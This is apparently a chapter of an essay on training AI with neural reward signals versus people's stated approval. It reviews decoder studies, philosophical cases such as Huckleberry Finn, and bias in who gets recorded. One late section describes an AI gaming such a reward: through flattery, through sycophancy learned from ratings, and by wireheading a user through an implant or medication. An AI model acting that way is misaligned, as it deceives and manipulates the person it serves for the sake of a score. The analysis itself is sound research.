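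The decoder got 61.3% of choices right, against 50% for guessing. It beat chance reliably for nine of the 17 people, with 68% correct, but got only 53.5% for the other eight. In both groups, it gave its predicted choice an average probability of about 73%. For the nine, the success rate rose by about eight percentage points when the predicted probability rose by ten, but for the other eight the two were unrelated. If a developer built a reward from such a decoder without checking it on each person, about half the participants would contribute numbers that looked normal but carried almost no information about their choices.

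Smith and colleagues suggest that some people may have been unpredictable because they didn't pay attention to the pictures. Scanner noise could also be a cause. They had already excluded eight other people who moved their heads too much. The decoder was better at predicting a group's average valuations, even when the group included the unpredictable people.

It also did better with the whole brain than with the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex alone. Smith and colleagues point out that attention and arousal tend to rise with value, so activity in many other regions helps with prediction. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, similarly predicted up to 61.2% of choices between food packages from activity in a frontal region and a region involved in vision. Using signals of attention and arousal is fine for predicting snack choices but riskier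 for training an AI. If a decoder relies partly on arousal, the AI can raise its reward by being exciting, and the link between arousal and value found with snacks may then no longer hold.

Smith and colleagues did not test whether brain data predicted choices better than people's own answers did. They had reason to hope it would, since people answering hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that look virtuous. But their participants also rated every snack, and it would be surprising if those ratings predicted fewer than 61% of choices correctly.

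### When the two disagree

Sometimes a brain measure and a rating will disagree only because both are noisy. Let ρ be the correlation between the things they measure, and let the reliability of each be its correlation with a repeat of itself. If their errors are random and independent, the correlation a researcher should expect to see is

r = ρ × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of rating)

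If the neural response and the stated answer reflect exactly the same preference, ρ, their correlation without measurement error, is 1. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be only about 0.49. Anyone who forgot this would mistake noise from a bad headset for hidden preferences.

If the brain response reflects a preference that someone hides or hasn't noticed, it should predict something her rating misses, such as what she picks a week later when nobody is asking. But the response might measure something else, such as attention. It could then give consistent results each time without improving predictions of what she later chooses or endorses.

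Khaw and colleagues found a disagreement that is hard to classify. Thirty people in a scanner looked at six items from each of four classes: snacks, consumer goods, daily activities and environmental proposals. Afterwards they bid real money for the snacks, chose between the consumer goods, and rated how pleasant the activities were. For the environmental proposals, they said whether they would accept various increases in taxpayers' utility bills. Governments use this last method, called contingent valuation, to price things nobody buys, such as clean air.

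For the first three classes, activity in at least one of the two valuation regions rose with the value people gave. Khaw and colleagues found no such relation for the environmental proposals. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the correlation between average value and average activity was 0.88 for snacks and 0.34 for the proposals (p = 0.51). Participants said they would pay more for the proposals than they bid for snacks, yet the proposals produced less activity there. A developer who took B from this region would therefore reward an AI more for suggesting snacks than for backing the proposals.

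Those two correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on six points, one per item, and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. A better comparison is the gap in activity between each person's favourite and least favourite item. This gap differed across the four classes, but the difference disappeared when Khaw and colleagues left out the proposals.

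Random answers don't seem to explain the result, because people answered consistently when asked the same question again, and 15 of them later bid on the proposals and chose between them in ways that broadly matched their earlier answers. The brain measure could still have been too weak. Khaw and colleagues suggest that a scanner may miss differences between proposals when people see them mixed with familiar private goods, and that showing each item for two seconds may not suit environmental policy.

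They also suggest that people value such proposals by a different process, or by several. When they selected the 12 people whose brain activity rose with stated value on average, they found a correlation in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that other researchers link to cognitive control and to switching between strategies. They rightly warn against relying on this result, because selecting people for a positive correlation makes it easier to find one.

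The participants may have overstated how much they cared about the environment, since their payments were hypothetical. But the pleasantness ratings for daily activities involved no money either, and those did match brain activity. Earlier studies also found valuation signals when people made real donations to charity, so these regions can respond to public-spirited choices. A next experiment could have people pay real money towards environmental projects. If the valuation signal predicted their payments better than their survey answers did, that would suggest they had overstated their concern.

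In *Contradicted by the Brain*, Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022) recorded EEG from 31 people who watched 240 computer-generated faces at two per second and counted the ones they found attractive. After each batch of 60, participants picked out the attractive faces. For each participant, the researchers scored every face from 0 to 3 by how often that person had picked it, and trained a separate decoder.

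The decoders predicted these scores better than chance for 28 of the 31 people. The average AUC was about 0.70, though one figure caption gives 0.66. AUC is roughly the probability that a decoder ranks a preferred face above a less preferred one, so guessing would score 0.5. Davis and colleagues then used only faces a participant had never picked to train new decoders to separate those the whole group ranked in its top third from those in its bottom third. They could do this for 25 people. The new decoders beat chance for 13 of them, when about one such success would be expected by chance. The average AUC was 0.66 for those 13 and 0.60 for all 25.

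Davis and colleagues conclude that brain responses can contradict people's stated preferences, though they say the cause isn't clear. People may have found a face attractive but declined to pick it, perhaps because it was "not my type". They may have been unaware of any attraction, or the EEG may reflect their knowledge of what other people find attractive.

A more mundane explanation is that the faces were near misses. Someone who picks 15 faces out of 60 probably still prefers the sixteenth to the sixtieth, but both score zero. If her taste overlaps with the group's, the popular faces she passed over will tend to be the ones she almost picked. The EEG would then contain a finer ranking than her yes-or-no answers, without contradicting them.

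The difference between the responses at the back and front of the head fits this reading. At the back, the response grew with how often a person picked a face, while at the front it mainly separated faces she had picked from faces she hadn't. Popular faces that she never picked changed the response at the back but not at the front, as we would expect if she had nearly picked them. A simple check would be to have people rate each face from 0 to 100 and see whether the EEG adds any information beyond the ratings.

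Attention could explain some of the result as well. The brain responses here belong to the P3 family, which grows when something is relevant to a person's task, and the task was to count attractive faces. A face that made a participant hesitate would be relevant whether or not she liked it. The group's ranking also supplied the labels for the second set of decoders. If a developer treated those decoders' output as hidden preference, each person's reward would move towards the group's taste.

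### Whether a rewarding life is a good one

Suppose engineers solved these problems and could measure exactly how rewarding a person finds things. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin (2021) asks whether AI systems should aim at human reward at all. He points out that people value things in many ways, including through choices, desires, beliefs about what is good, and learned associations they may not be aware of. To choose between these, he proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on them would be good for that person.

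Butlin uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat some things as valuable when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count positively, and injury and illness count negatively. Ice cream, books and a particular friendship are not in the function, because people have to learn to value them. The reward function is in this sense more basic than a person's other values, which depend on how her life has gone.

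A life high in this kind of reward would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include good relationships, if people can only get a lot of social reward from real friends and family. That condition seems less certain now that many people talk to AI companions. If a companion produces as much social reward as a friend, a high-reward life might not contain any friends. Butlin compares this life with philosophers' lists of what makes a life good, and finds that knowledge and achievement are most likely to be missing. But people explore, play and learn without outside incentives, and some researchers explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If so, a high-reward life would also involve learning things and getting better at them.

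One of Butlin's own three doubts concerns the boundary between an agent and its environment. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the agent, like points in a game, but animals produce their own reward signals from what they see and taste. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the "agent" in the theory corresponds to only a part of the mind, which receives signals from the rest. Electrical stimulation of the right spot in the brain would be as good for that part as a full life, but few people would call the result good.

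*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about artificial agents, suggests one way to resist this conclusion. It argues that reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, so an agent rewarded for picking up trash may come to care about trash and not about reward. People may also care about things other than reward. The example in *two notions of a goal* is someone eating ice cream. The state she pursues is eating it, and the reward signal is how her brain registers success. An AI that learned what state she pursues would bring her ice cream, while one that learned only the reward signal might look for a way to stimulate her brain. A neural approval signal records the brain's response, so it isn't enough by itself to distinguish the two.

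Butlin also doubts that anyone knows how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including life in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine", which gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. Most people who consider this machine think life in it would lack something important. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a pleasant life in the machine need not be highly rewarding. Berridge's work makes this harder to settle because it suggests that the dopamine signals most often associated with reward have more to do with wanting than with pleasure.

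Finally, a person may not have a single reward function. Psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems, and these may use different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people come to value things, in which case there may be no such function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a related objection to stated preferences. It disputes both that a reward function can represent people's preferences and that preferences adequately represent their values. So the r in Donoso's objective is also a simplification. But if several systems do learn values separately, B has an extra problem, because B's value for the same person and output could depend on which system the developer chose to record.

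## Which should count when brain response and statement conflict

Ana, a hypothetical volunteer, has written a novel and wants to know whether it is ready for publishers. She compares two replies from a chatbot while a scanner records her brain activity. In the first, the chatbot calls the book dazzling and tells her to send it out today. In the second, it warns that the middle third drags, lists the scenes to cut, and predicts that publishers will stop reading at chapter nine. Ana says she prefers the second reply, but her valuation signal is much higher for the first.

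If the signal accurately shows how rewarding she found each reply, and a second session would give the same result, better measurement cannot resolve the conflict. The developer has to decide whether her brain response or her statement should shape the AI.

### Reasons to trust the response

Ana may not be telling the truth. She might want the researchers to see her as a serious writer. If she rates replies for a living, she may have noticed that the company keeps raters who rate frank replies highly. Donoso, in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), credits brain signals with "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" because some valuation processes need no voluntary action or intent. Activity in the ventral striatum is certainly harder to fake than a button press.

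But a signal that nobody can fake may still not measure what the developer needs to know. Ana's brain response shows that she finds praise pleasant, but the developer asked which reply the AI should give. If the developer worries that she lied, a more direct check would be to let her choose anonymously, or to wait and see which reply she uses. Regardless of how her striatum responded, she was probably sincere if she prints the list of scenes and starts cutting.

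Ana could also be sincere and wrong, since people don't always know what they enjoy. How much this matters depends on what she is claiming. "Praise leaves me cold" is a claim about her feelings, and the signal could show that it is false. "I want the AI to tell me the truth about my book" is closer to a decision. She can make that decision knowing that praise would feel better, so a scan confirming this gives her no reason to change her mind.

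The most interesting argument for the brain response is that people sometimes respond better than they believe.

### Huckleberry Finn's sympathy

The standard example comes from Mark Twain. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling by raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience torments him because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards despises himself for being weak.

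Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. They come from his conscience and concern property and what he owes Miss Watson. His only motive for helping Jim escape is sympathy, which Bennett uses to mean any kind of fellow-feeling. If asked to rate the two options, Huck would have rated turning Jim in more highly. An AI trained on his statements would have turned Jim in, while one trained on his brain response might have helped Jim escape.

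Bennett's contrasting case is Heinrich Himmler, who acted on his principles despite his feelings. Himmler told SS generals that mass murder was hard on men with ordinary human feelings, and he praised those who kept the feelings and did it anyway. His involuntary reactions were also better than his principles. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to this inner conflict.

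Bennett treats Huck's sympathy as an unreasoned pull, but Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck has come to perceive Jim as a person during their travels, without ever putting it to himself in those words. She thinks this is largely what stops him from turning Jim in. Philosophers call doing the right thing against one's own best judgement "inverse akrasia". A review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Huck earns praise because he responds to the right moral reasons, even though he cannot recognise them as moral reasons. Sliwa (2016) disagrees and argues that an act has moral worth only if the person knows it is right.

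For training, a developer needs to know whether Huck's response reflected something that his statement missed, but doesn't need to settle whether he deserves praise. Someone who sides with Sliwa can still think the response did reflect something more.

The developer also doesn't need to work out which was the real Huck. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses a family of views on which people are responsible for conduct that reveals what they truly care about, whether or not they endorse it. It concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves. That seems like good advice for neurotechnology too. Anyone who says "the scan shows what Ana really wants" is assuming that her brain response has more authority than her decision, which is the point in dispute.

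### How far the argument goes

Bennett himself does not give sympathy a "blank cheque". He imagines a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when the doctor approaches. If she followed her sympathy, she would keep the doctor away. He also thinks someone fighting for the Allies in the Second World War was right not to let its horrors turn him into a pacifist. Ana looks more like the mother than like Huck, because she is drawn to what is pleasant now, while her judgement is about what will help later.

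Some people have no sympathetic brain response that could correct a cruel statement. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian, preached that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see it. Bennett finds little sign that Edwards ever felt uneasy about this out of sympathy for the sinners. A brain scan of Edwards contemplating hell might have looked like approval, and that reading might have been correct.

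Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that even Huck's sympathies are unreliable. Late in the novel, a family is holding Jim captive, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks playing at a romantic prison escape instead. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which wrecks his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick worked. Earlier, when Jim talks of rescuing his enslaved children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them and not for the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's moral assumptions often shape his sympathies, so his sympathies are a poor check on those assumptions.

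Clarke's second objection is more serious for anyone training an AI. Even when Huck protects Jim, it's unclear what he is responding to. He may have recognised that Jim is a person, or only sensed that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves get. Near the end of the novel he decides that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and doesn't challenge slavery. Both explanations fit what Huck did in the canoe, but they have opposite implications for the next person who escapes. An AI has to apply what it learns to new cases, and a response alone doesn't show which feature of the case prompted it. When someone makes a statement, one can at least ask them why.

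The example is also a little too convenient. Readers can tell that Huck's response was better than his principle because they already know, independently of his feelings, that slavery is wrong. A developer has no such knowledge when the moral answer is still in dispute. Following the response when it is the better guide is good advice, but the developer can't use it without first knowing when that is.

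Part of the argument still applies to Ana. She may believe that proper writers should put up with brutal criticism, and the accurate reply may have been needlessly cruel. If so, her brain responded to cruelty that she had learned to ignore on principle. The developer could test this by showing her a third reply that makes the same criticisms kindly. If her signal rises as high as it did for the flattering reply, she was probably reacting to the tone. If it stays low, she probably wanted the praise.

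### What approval involves

The best argument for counting the statement is that approving is something a person does. Ana can hold back her approval until she has reread chapter nine, approve of a reply with reservations, or change her mind next week. If a friend follows the chatbot's advice on her recommendation and gets forty rejections, the friend can ask her to explain herself. It would be odd to ask her to justify the response in her ventral striatum, because it happens to her and she can't withhold it without leaving the scanner.

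This is a reason to count what people endorse on reflection, and to count their ratings only so far as they express that endorsement. A tired rater on her two-hundredth comparison of the day is hardly making a judgment she would stand behind, so her click deserves little more weight than her brain response.

People also disown some of their desires. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by Sider, briefly sets out the distinctions the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to explain how this is possible. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves the person to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want the craving to move him. Ana is a much milder case. She enjoys praise, but she wants her interest in the truth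 to decide which advice she gets. A developer who trained an AI on her neural signal would be mistaking her enjoyment of praise for approval of advice that flatters her.

Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which desires move him a wanton. Most people are wantons about small things. Ana probably has no opinion on whether she ought to enjoy one typeface more than another, so if her brain responds better to one, using that signal doesn't override any judgment of hers. That people can disown a desire is a reason for caution only where they have an opinion about which desires they should have.

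Frankfurt's distinctions have an awkward result for Huck, though, because Huck disowns his sympathy. He wants his conscience to move him, and he is ashamed when it doesn't. A developer can therefore use the distinctions to identify which desires a person endorses, but not to judge whether those desires are good. In cases like Huck's, a developer who always sides with the endorsed desire will side with the slave hunters.

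### Responses with a discredited origin

Suppose the accurate reply also recommends an editor whose name sounds foreign to Ana, and her signal dips. She sincerely says the name makes no difference to her. Most people would want the AI to learn from what she said. Clarke cites psychological research suggesting that prejudice and parochial habits of thought shape our ordinary empathetic responses, so dips like this one may be common.

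Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a general reason for discounting such responses. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The discovery takes away your grounds for the belief but doesn't show that it is false. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments use the same reasoning to conclude that some of our values are unjustified, on the grounds that natural selection shaped them and does not track moral truth.

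Global versions of these arguments target all moral values, while local versions target particular ones, such as retribution or the preference for one's own species. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial and consider the global versions arguably the least plausible. They suggest that if discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, a procedure for combining preferences might have to exclude theirs.

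Ana's dip at the foreign name is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Her pleasure in praise may be another, if humans came to enjoy praise because status in a small group helped their ancestors survive. That history would explain why praise feels good whether or not the novel deserves it. Her pleasure would still be real, but it would be poor evidence that the novel is ready.

But origins don't neatly separate responses from statements. Dale and Saad are writing about values in general, and stated principles can have deeply discreditable origins too, as Huck's did in a slave-owning society.

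Someone who learns where a response came from can decide against it, but the response may persist. Ana can think about why foreign names bother her and ask the developer to ignore the dip in her signal, though the dip may recur for years after she has decided that it shouldn't. People can revise their principles in the same way, though not easily. Bennett thinks Huck could not conceive of any morality except the one he had learned, and Clarke replies that a boy in his position must have known what abolitionists believed.

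### Six things an AI could aim at

Whether a person's brain response or their statement is the better guide depends on what the AI is supposed to aim at. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six possible aims, and for most of them an accurate statement is the better guide.

| Aim | What the AI does | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | The accurate reply, if she asked for frankness |
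| Expressed intentions | What she meant | The accurate reply, probably with some tact |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Whichever reply she goes back to and uses |
| Ideal preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | The accurate reply, if publishers would reject the book as it stands |
| Interests | What is best for her | The accurate reply, unless it would make her give up writing |
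| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | The accurate reply, if honesty matters more than comfort |

Brain responses aren't on the list. Revealed preferences come closest, because an observer can learn about both without asking the person anything. But revealed preferences depend on behaviour, and Ana did nothing in the scanner except read.

Most of Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences apply to brain responses as well. People want things that harm them, and some want to see others fail. They also adapt to bad circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who reconcile themselves to deprivation because they have little hope of anything better. A writer who has been rejected many times might respond strongly to slight encouragement, and an AI trained on that response would continue to give her only slight encouragement.

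Statements fit the list better, but Gabriel doesn't settle for instructions or intentions either, since both can be foolish or wicked. He argues for principles that combine several of these aims and that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Such principles would presumably give great weight to what Ana says about advice on her own novel, but none to what Huck says about whether Jim goes free, because Jim's freedom isn't Huck's to decide. On this reading, Huck's case shows less about brains and statements than it first seemed to, because the problem is mainly that Huck is the wrong person to ask.

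Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to making preferences the target at all. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. If Ana reaches her preference by weighing the pleasure of praise against her hope of publication, she may not have formed it while she is still reading, and the scanner might record only one of the things she is weighing. They also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Donoso's objective still has to put Ana's pleasure and her judgement on one scale, with the weight α setting how much each counts relative to the other.

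Their alternative is to align each AI with standards that suit its role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. A good adviser on manuscripts would be honest and reasonably kind, even on a day when Ana would rather hear something else. This counts against relying on either her rating or her signal, but more against the signal, because people negotiate standards by making statements and giving reasons for them, not through reflexes. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular reply is kind enough, and Ana's signal might be useful for that.

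### What happens when an AI maximises the response

So far Ana has compared two replies that already existed. A signal is harder to rely on during training, because the AI's replies keep changing in whatever direction raises the score.

Suppose Ana's signal rises by 2 for each sentence of praise and by 1 for each sentence of useful criticism. The developer records her reading replies that contain equal amounts of both. A reply with one of each scores 3, and a reply with five of each scores 15, so in these recordings the signal tracks the number of useful criticisms perfectly. The developer then trains an AI to write ten-sentence replies that maximise the signal. The highest-scoring reply is ten sentences of praise, which scores 20 and contains no criticism. The decoder has made no mistake and the signal still measures the same thing, but it no longer correlates with anything useful to Ana.

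The drift penalty in Donoso's objective would slow this process down, but it applies to unusual replies whether they are good or bad.

Ratings can teach flattery too. If raters pick replies that agree with them slightly more often than those replies deserve, the AI learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on Ana's statements could also teach the AI to sound stern instead, because she can't easily tell which criticisms of her own novel are accurate and may mistake sternness for honesty.

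Still, a rater who notices flattery can mark it down, and a developer can tell raters to watch for it. Ana can't correct her striatum's response in this way, and she may not know what is affecting it. If a well-timed compliment or a hint of suspense at the end of each reply raises the signal, training will favour these tricks even if nobody chose them. Habit might offer some protection, since a signal that depends on surprise would fade as she came to expect praise, but the AI could then score better by making its praise stronger each time or less predictable.

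Adding the brain signal to the ratings helps only if the two have different faults. If flattery raises both, it will also raise their sum. In Ana's case, flattery doesn't raise the rating, so adding the signal would give flattery more influence than it has on the rating alone.

An AI could also raise a number computed from someone's brain without using words. Dale and Saad describe wireheading, in which a system gains control of its own reward signal and pursues that instead of the goal it stood for. They cite James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 work, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Dale and Saad are concerned with an AI that tampers with itself, but when the reward comes from Ana's brain, the AI can raise it by acting on her. A chatbot can do this only with words. A system that also controlled her medication would have more options, and one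 connected to an implant could stimulate the region that supplies its reward. That would raise her signal higher than any honest reply could, regardless of what was in her novel.

An AI that maximises statements of approval can go wrong in a similar way, by deceiving or pressuring people into saying yes. But if Ana approves of a reply because the AI lied to her, she can withdraw her approval when she finds out, since approval based on a lie is defective. A strong response caused by an electrode isn't defective as a response, so the signal gives no grounds for objecting to the electrode, and the objection has to come from Ana or someone speaking for her.

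### Evidence, check or replacement

Whether a developer should use the neural signal depends largely on whether it would serve as evidence about a person's judgement, as a check on that judgement, or as a replacement for it.

When the signal serves as evidence, the developer is still trying to find out what Ana would endorse, and gives the signal weight only to the extent that it predicts this. The possibility that people lie or introspect poorly is some reason to consult the signal here. Huck's case is not, because his sympathy would mislead a developer about his judgement. If Ana has read both replies carefully and answered in private, there is little left for the signal to predict. Donoso considers a proposal that brain data are worth using when they cost less than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the information, but people can usually just state a considered verdict.

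Other brain signals may be better evidence than the reward signal. Donoso suggests that markers of effort and self-control could show when an evaluation was difficult or ambiguous. If Ana's scan showed signs of self-control while she read the praise, this would suggest that she noticed its pull and resisted it, which would support her statement. These markers would have the same problems of interpretation as any other brain activity, but they would at least be evidence about whether she resisted.

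When the signal serves as a check, it never enters the reward, and a conflict with the statement prompts someone to look again. Bennett gives sympathy a similar role. His example is Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something near a pacifist. Horror made Owen reconsider his principles, but he revised them himself and could defend the result. In the same way, the developer could show Ana the conflict and ask whether the accurate reply was too harsh. She might lower her rating or stand by it. What remains of the Huckleberry Finn argument best supports this use of the signal, because the response is considered but does not decide the outcome.

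Clarke's objections limit what a check can do. During the mock escape, a check would have found no conflict between Huck's sympathies and his judgement, so the absence of a conflict doesn't show that a judgement is sound. Repeated questioning could also wear people down until they give the answer their signal suggested. And if the developer penalises the AI whenever a conflict occurs, the signal affects the reward again, and the AI may learn to write bland replies that provoke no response.

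Donoso suggests using signals of novelty or salience to pick out replies for closer evaluation, which would work as a check. He also suggests using signs of negative feeling to penalise outputs, but that would count against Ana's accurate reply because the truth was painful.

When the signal replaces the judgement, nobody asks the person what they think. Kim and colleagues come close to this with their simulated robot arm. They present decoded brain signals as a way to refine its behaviour without handcrafted supervision, though the arm also received rewards for success. Replacement seems harmless when a robot is moving a can and everyone agrees on where it should go, but it is much harder to defend for Ana. Doubts about her honesty or self-knowledge are reasons to question her more carefully, and the developer cannot tell from Huck's example when her brain response is wiser than her judgement.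 The risks of debunked responses and of exploitation by the AI are also greatest here, since there is no statement to check the response against.

Donoso describes his neural term as a complement to what people say, not a replacement, but adding it to the reward doesn't guarantee this. If α is large enough to rank the flattering reply higher, the signal has replaced Ana's judgement for this pair. A developer who wanted a complement could use the signal only to choose between replies that she rates equally.

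The case for replacing statements with brain responses is strongest for people who cannot answer, such as some people in the late stages of ALS. If someone never had a chance to say what she wanted, the signal and the people who know her may be the only evidence. But many people with ALS can still speak when they learn what is coming, and someone could ask them then. A woman in this position might want her carers to follow the signal about music and room temperature but ignore it about visitors and medical treatment. Her statement would authorize them to use the signal and set limits on that use, which no brain response could do for her.

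## Whose brains get recorded and decoded

Ana, the novelist, had her brain scanned, but most people never will. The reasons usually have nothing to do with whether their approval ought to count. They live too far away, their hair keeps the electrodes off their scalp, their data look noisy, or they don't want a company to own a recording of their brain. These obstacles affect some people more than others, so the people whose brains supply a neural reward may be unrepresentative before anyone has discussed whom to include.

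### Getting to the laboratory

Santaniello and colleagues used paper and online flyers to find their 25 volunteers, aged 19 to 27. This is ordinary practice because university laboratories need people who can come in during working hours, and students live nearby and are cheap to recruit. *The Necessity of Taking Culture and Context into Account* describes most EEG research as dominated by privileged groups, particularly white, college-educated people. It adds that researchers often don't report who took part and then generalise as if the sample were representative.

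Brain data are expensive, as *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* notes, which further narrows who gets recorded. Donoso sensibly plans to save the data for a few training steps, but this means a few recorded people could have a lot of influence. Suppose a developer collects ratings online from 10,000 people and brain recordings from 40. The weight α in Donoso's objective would then set both how much brain responses count relative to ratings and how much those 40 people count relative to the 10,000.

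Researchers can partly overcome distance by taking equipment to the people they want to record. *Implementation of mobile EEG for resting-state and visual evoked potentials* reports recordings from young children in rural Ethiopia, made with a mobile headset whose dry electrodes need no gel. The researchers first interviewed 16 community members and 24 healthcare providers about whether people would accept the technique. An fMRI scanner weighs several tonnes and is much harder to move, so signals from the ventral striatum will come mostly from people who live near a scanner.

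### Hair, skin and metal

EEG electrodes need steady contact with the scalp, but most research systems hold them in a cap that sits on top of the hair, which works badly for dense, tightly coiled hair. *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles* (Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ordinary cap electrodes with 16 electrodes anchored in braids, twists or loose hair by 3D-printed attachments, in 17 adults. A fifth of the cap electrodes, or about three per person, failed to connect, compared with 0.1% of the anchored ones. The anchored electrodes also gave a better signal and were no less comfortable.

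The problem is the cap, and engineers have known how to fix it since at least 2020, when Arnelle Etienne and colleagues described electrodes that clip between cornrows. But laboratories may not use them. *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation* points out that researchers are unlikely to use one system for thin hair and another for afro-textured hair in the same experiment, because the hardware may behave differently. This is a reasonable worry for anyone training a decoder, which might learn to treat differences between the two systems as approval. The tutorial recommends net-based systems instead, because experimenters can move hair around each electrode and pass braids through the gaps. Asking people to undo their braids is a worse solution, since it can take hours and gives them a good reason not to take part.

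fNIRS has two problems, which *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS* separates. Thick, curly hair keeps the light sources and detectors away from the scalp, and melanin absorbs some of the light that does get through. In *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data*, people with darker skin had more unusable channels, and so did people with black or red hair. Hair texture didn't significantly change these effects, so a device that solved the contact problem would still have to deal with pigment. Many devices brighten their light automatically to compensate, but *Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research* says they still need close and stable contact.

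A headband on the forehead, like the one Santaniello and colleagues used, avoids most of the hair, but it records only from the front of the brain, and the skin there still absorbs light.

Hair and skin don't themselves interfere with MRI, but the scanner's magnet can heat or move metal, so safety staff turn away people with some pacemakers, older implants or metal fragments in their eyes. They also turn away people who can't lie flat and still in a narrow tube, or who panic when they try. Many of these people are old or ill, and their reactions are among those that matter most if the AI is going to give medical advice.

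### Noisy data, left-handers and diagnoses

Some people are recorded but left out of the data because researchers discard recordings with too much movement or too little signal, usually for good technical reasons. Kothe, Hanada and colleagues (2024) kept such recordings in *On decoding of rapid motor imagery in a diverse population*. They recruited 32 people, mainly through an online advertisement, and asked them to imagine tapping with the left or right hand while wearing an fNIRS cap. If the signal was still poor after 20 to 30 minutes of adjustment, the researchers recorded the session anyway.

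The study's best decoder correctly guessed which hand people imagined moving in 54.7% of trials across all 61 sessions, where chance is 50%. Excluding people whose sensors barely touched the scalp over the relevant area raised accuracy to 59.1%. Both figures are low, partly because the imagined movement lasted only two seconds. But the exclusion roughly doubled the decoder's margin over chance, and demographic factors alone explained more than half of the variation in signal quality. A developer who publishes only the higher figure makes the decoder look more accurate by changing who is in the sample.

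Studies also exclude people before recording starts. Many brain-imaging studies accept only right-handed volunteers. Left-handers, who make up about a tenth of the population, more often process language partly or mainly on the right side of the brain, which blurs group averages. Studies also routinely leave out people with psychiatric or neurological diagnoses. This happens even in research on inclusion. For *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality*, Yücel, Anderson and colleagues (2024) recruited 115 people of varied ancestry to find out how hair and skin affect fNIRS, but excluded anyone who reported a psychiatric or neurological disorder or who took psychoactive medication.

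Excluding people with a diagnosis is harmless in a study of hair and removes a possible confounder, but it would be a serious omission in a reward signal. Depression can change how people respond to reward, and many people with depression ask chatbots for advice. An AI trained only on the brains of people without a diagnosis would learn nothing from the responses of those who have one, even though nobody had decided that their approval shouldn't count.

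Finally, decoders can fail on people who pass every check. Carmen Vidaurre and Benjamin Blankertz estimated in 2010 that 15 to 30% of users cannot control a brain-computer interface. That estimate concerns systems that people operate deliberately, often by imagining movements, and may not apply to responses that arise without effort. But the snack experiment by Smith and colleagues needed no deliberate control, and its decoder still did no better than chance for 8 of 17 people. Dropping such people loses their approval entirely and keeping them adds mostly noise, whereas collecting ratings would at least include them.

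### Predictions that fail for some groups

A decoder can also work well on average and badly for a particular group. The best evidence comes from studies that predict people's test scores and traits from fMRI scans. *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 948 adults and 5,351 children in the United States, most of them white. Its models predicted scores on measures such as reading, grip strength and working memory from how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while people rested. The researchers then compared African American participants with white participants who had similar scores and had moved about as much in the scanner.

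In adults, the models predicted six measures reasonably well, and for five of them the errors were larger for African Americans than for white participants. In children, they predicted ten measures reasonably well, and the errors for African Americans were larger on four and smaller on one. Models trained only on African Americans predicted their scores better, but still less accurately than white participants' scores, so unequal numbers in the training data explain only part of the gap.

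Some of the errors also leaned in one direction. The children's models underpredicted cognitive scores more for African Americans, and overpredicted problems such as rule-breaking. If a decoder of approval made similar errors, recording more people wouldn't help, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

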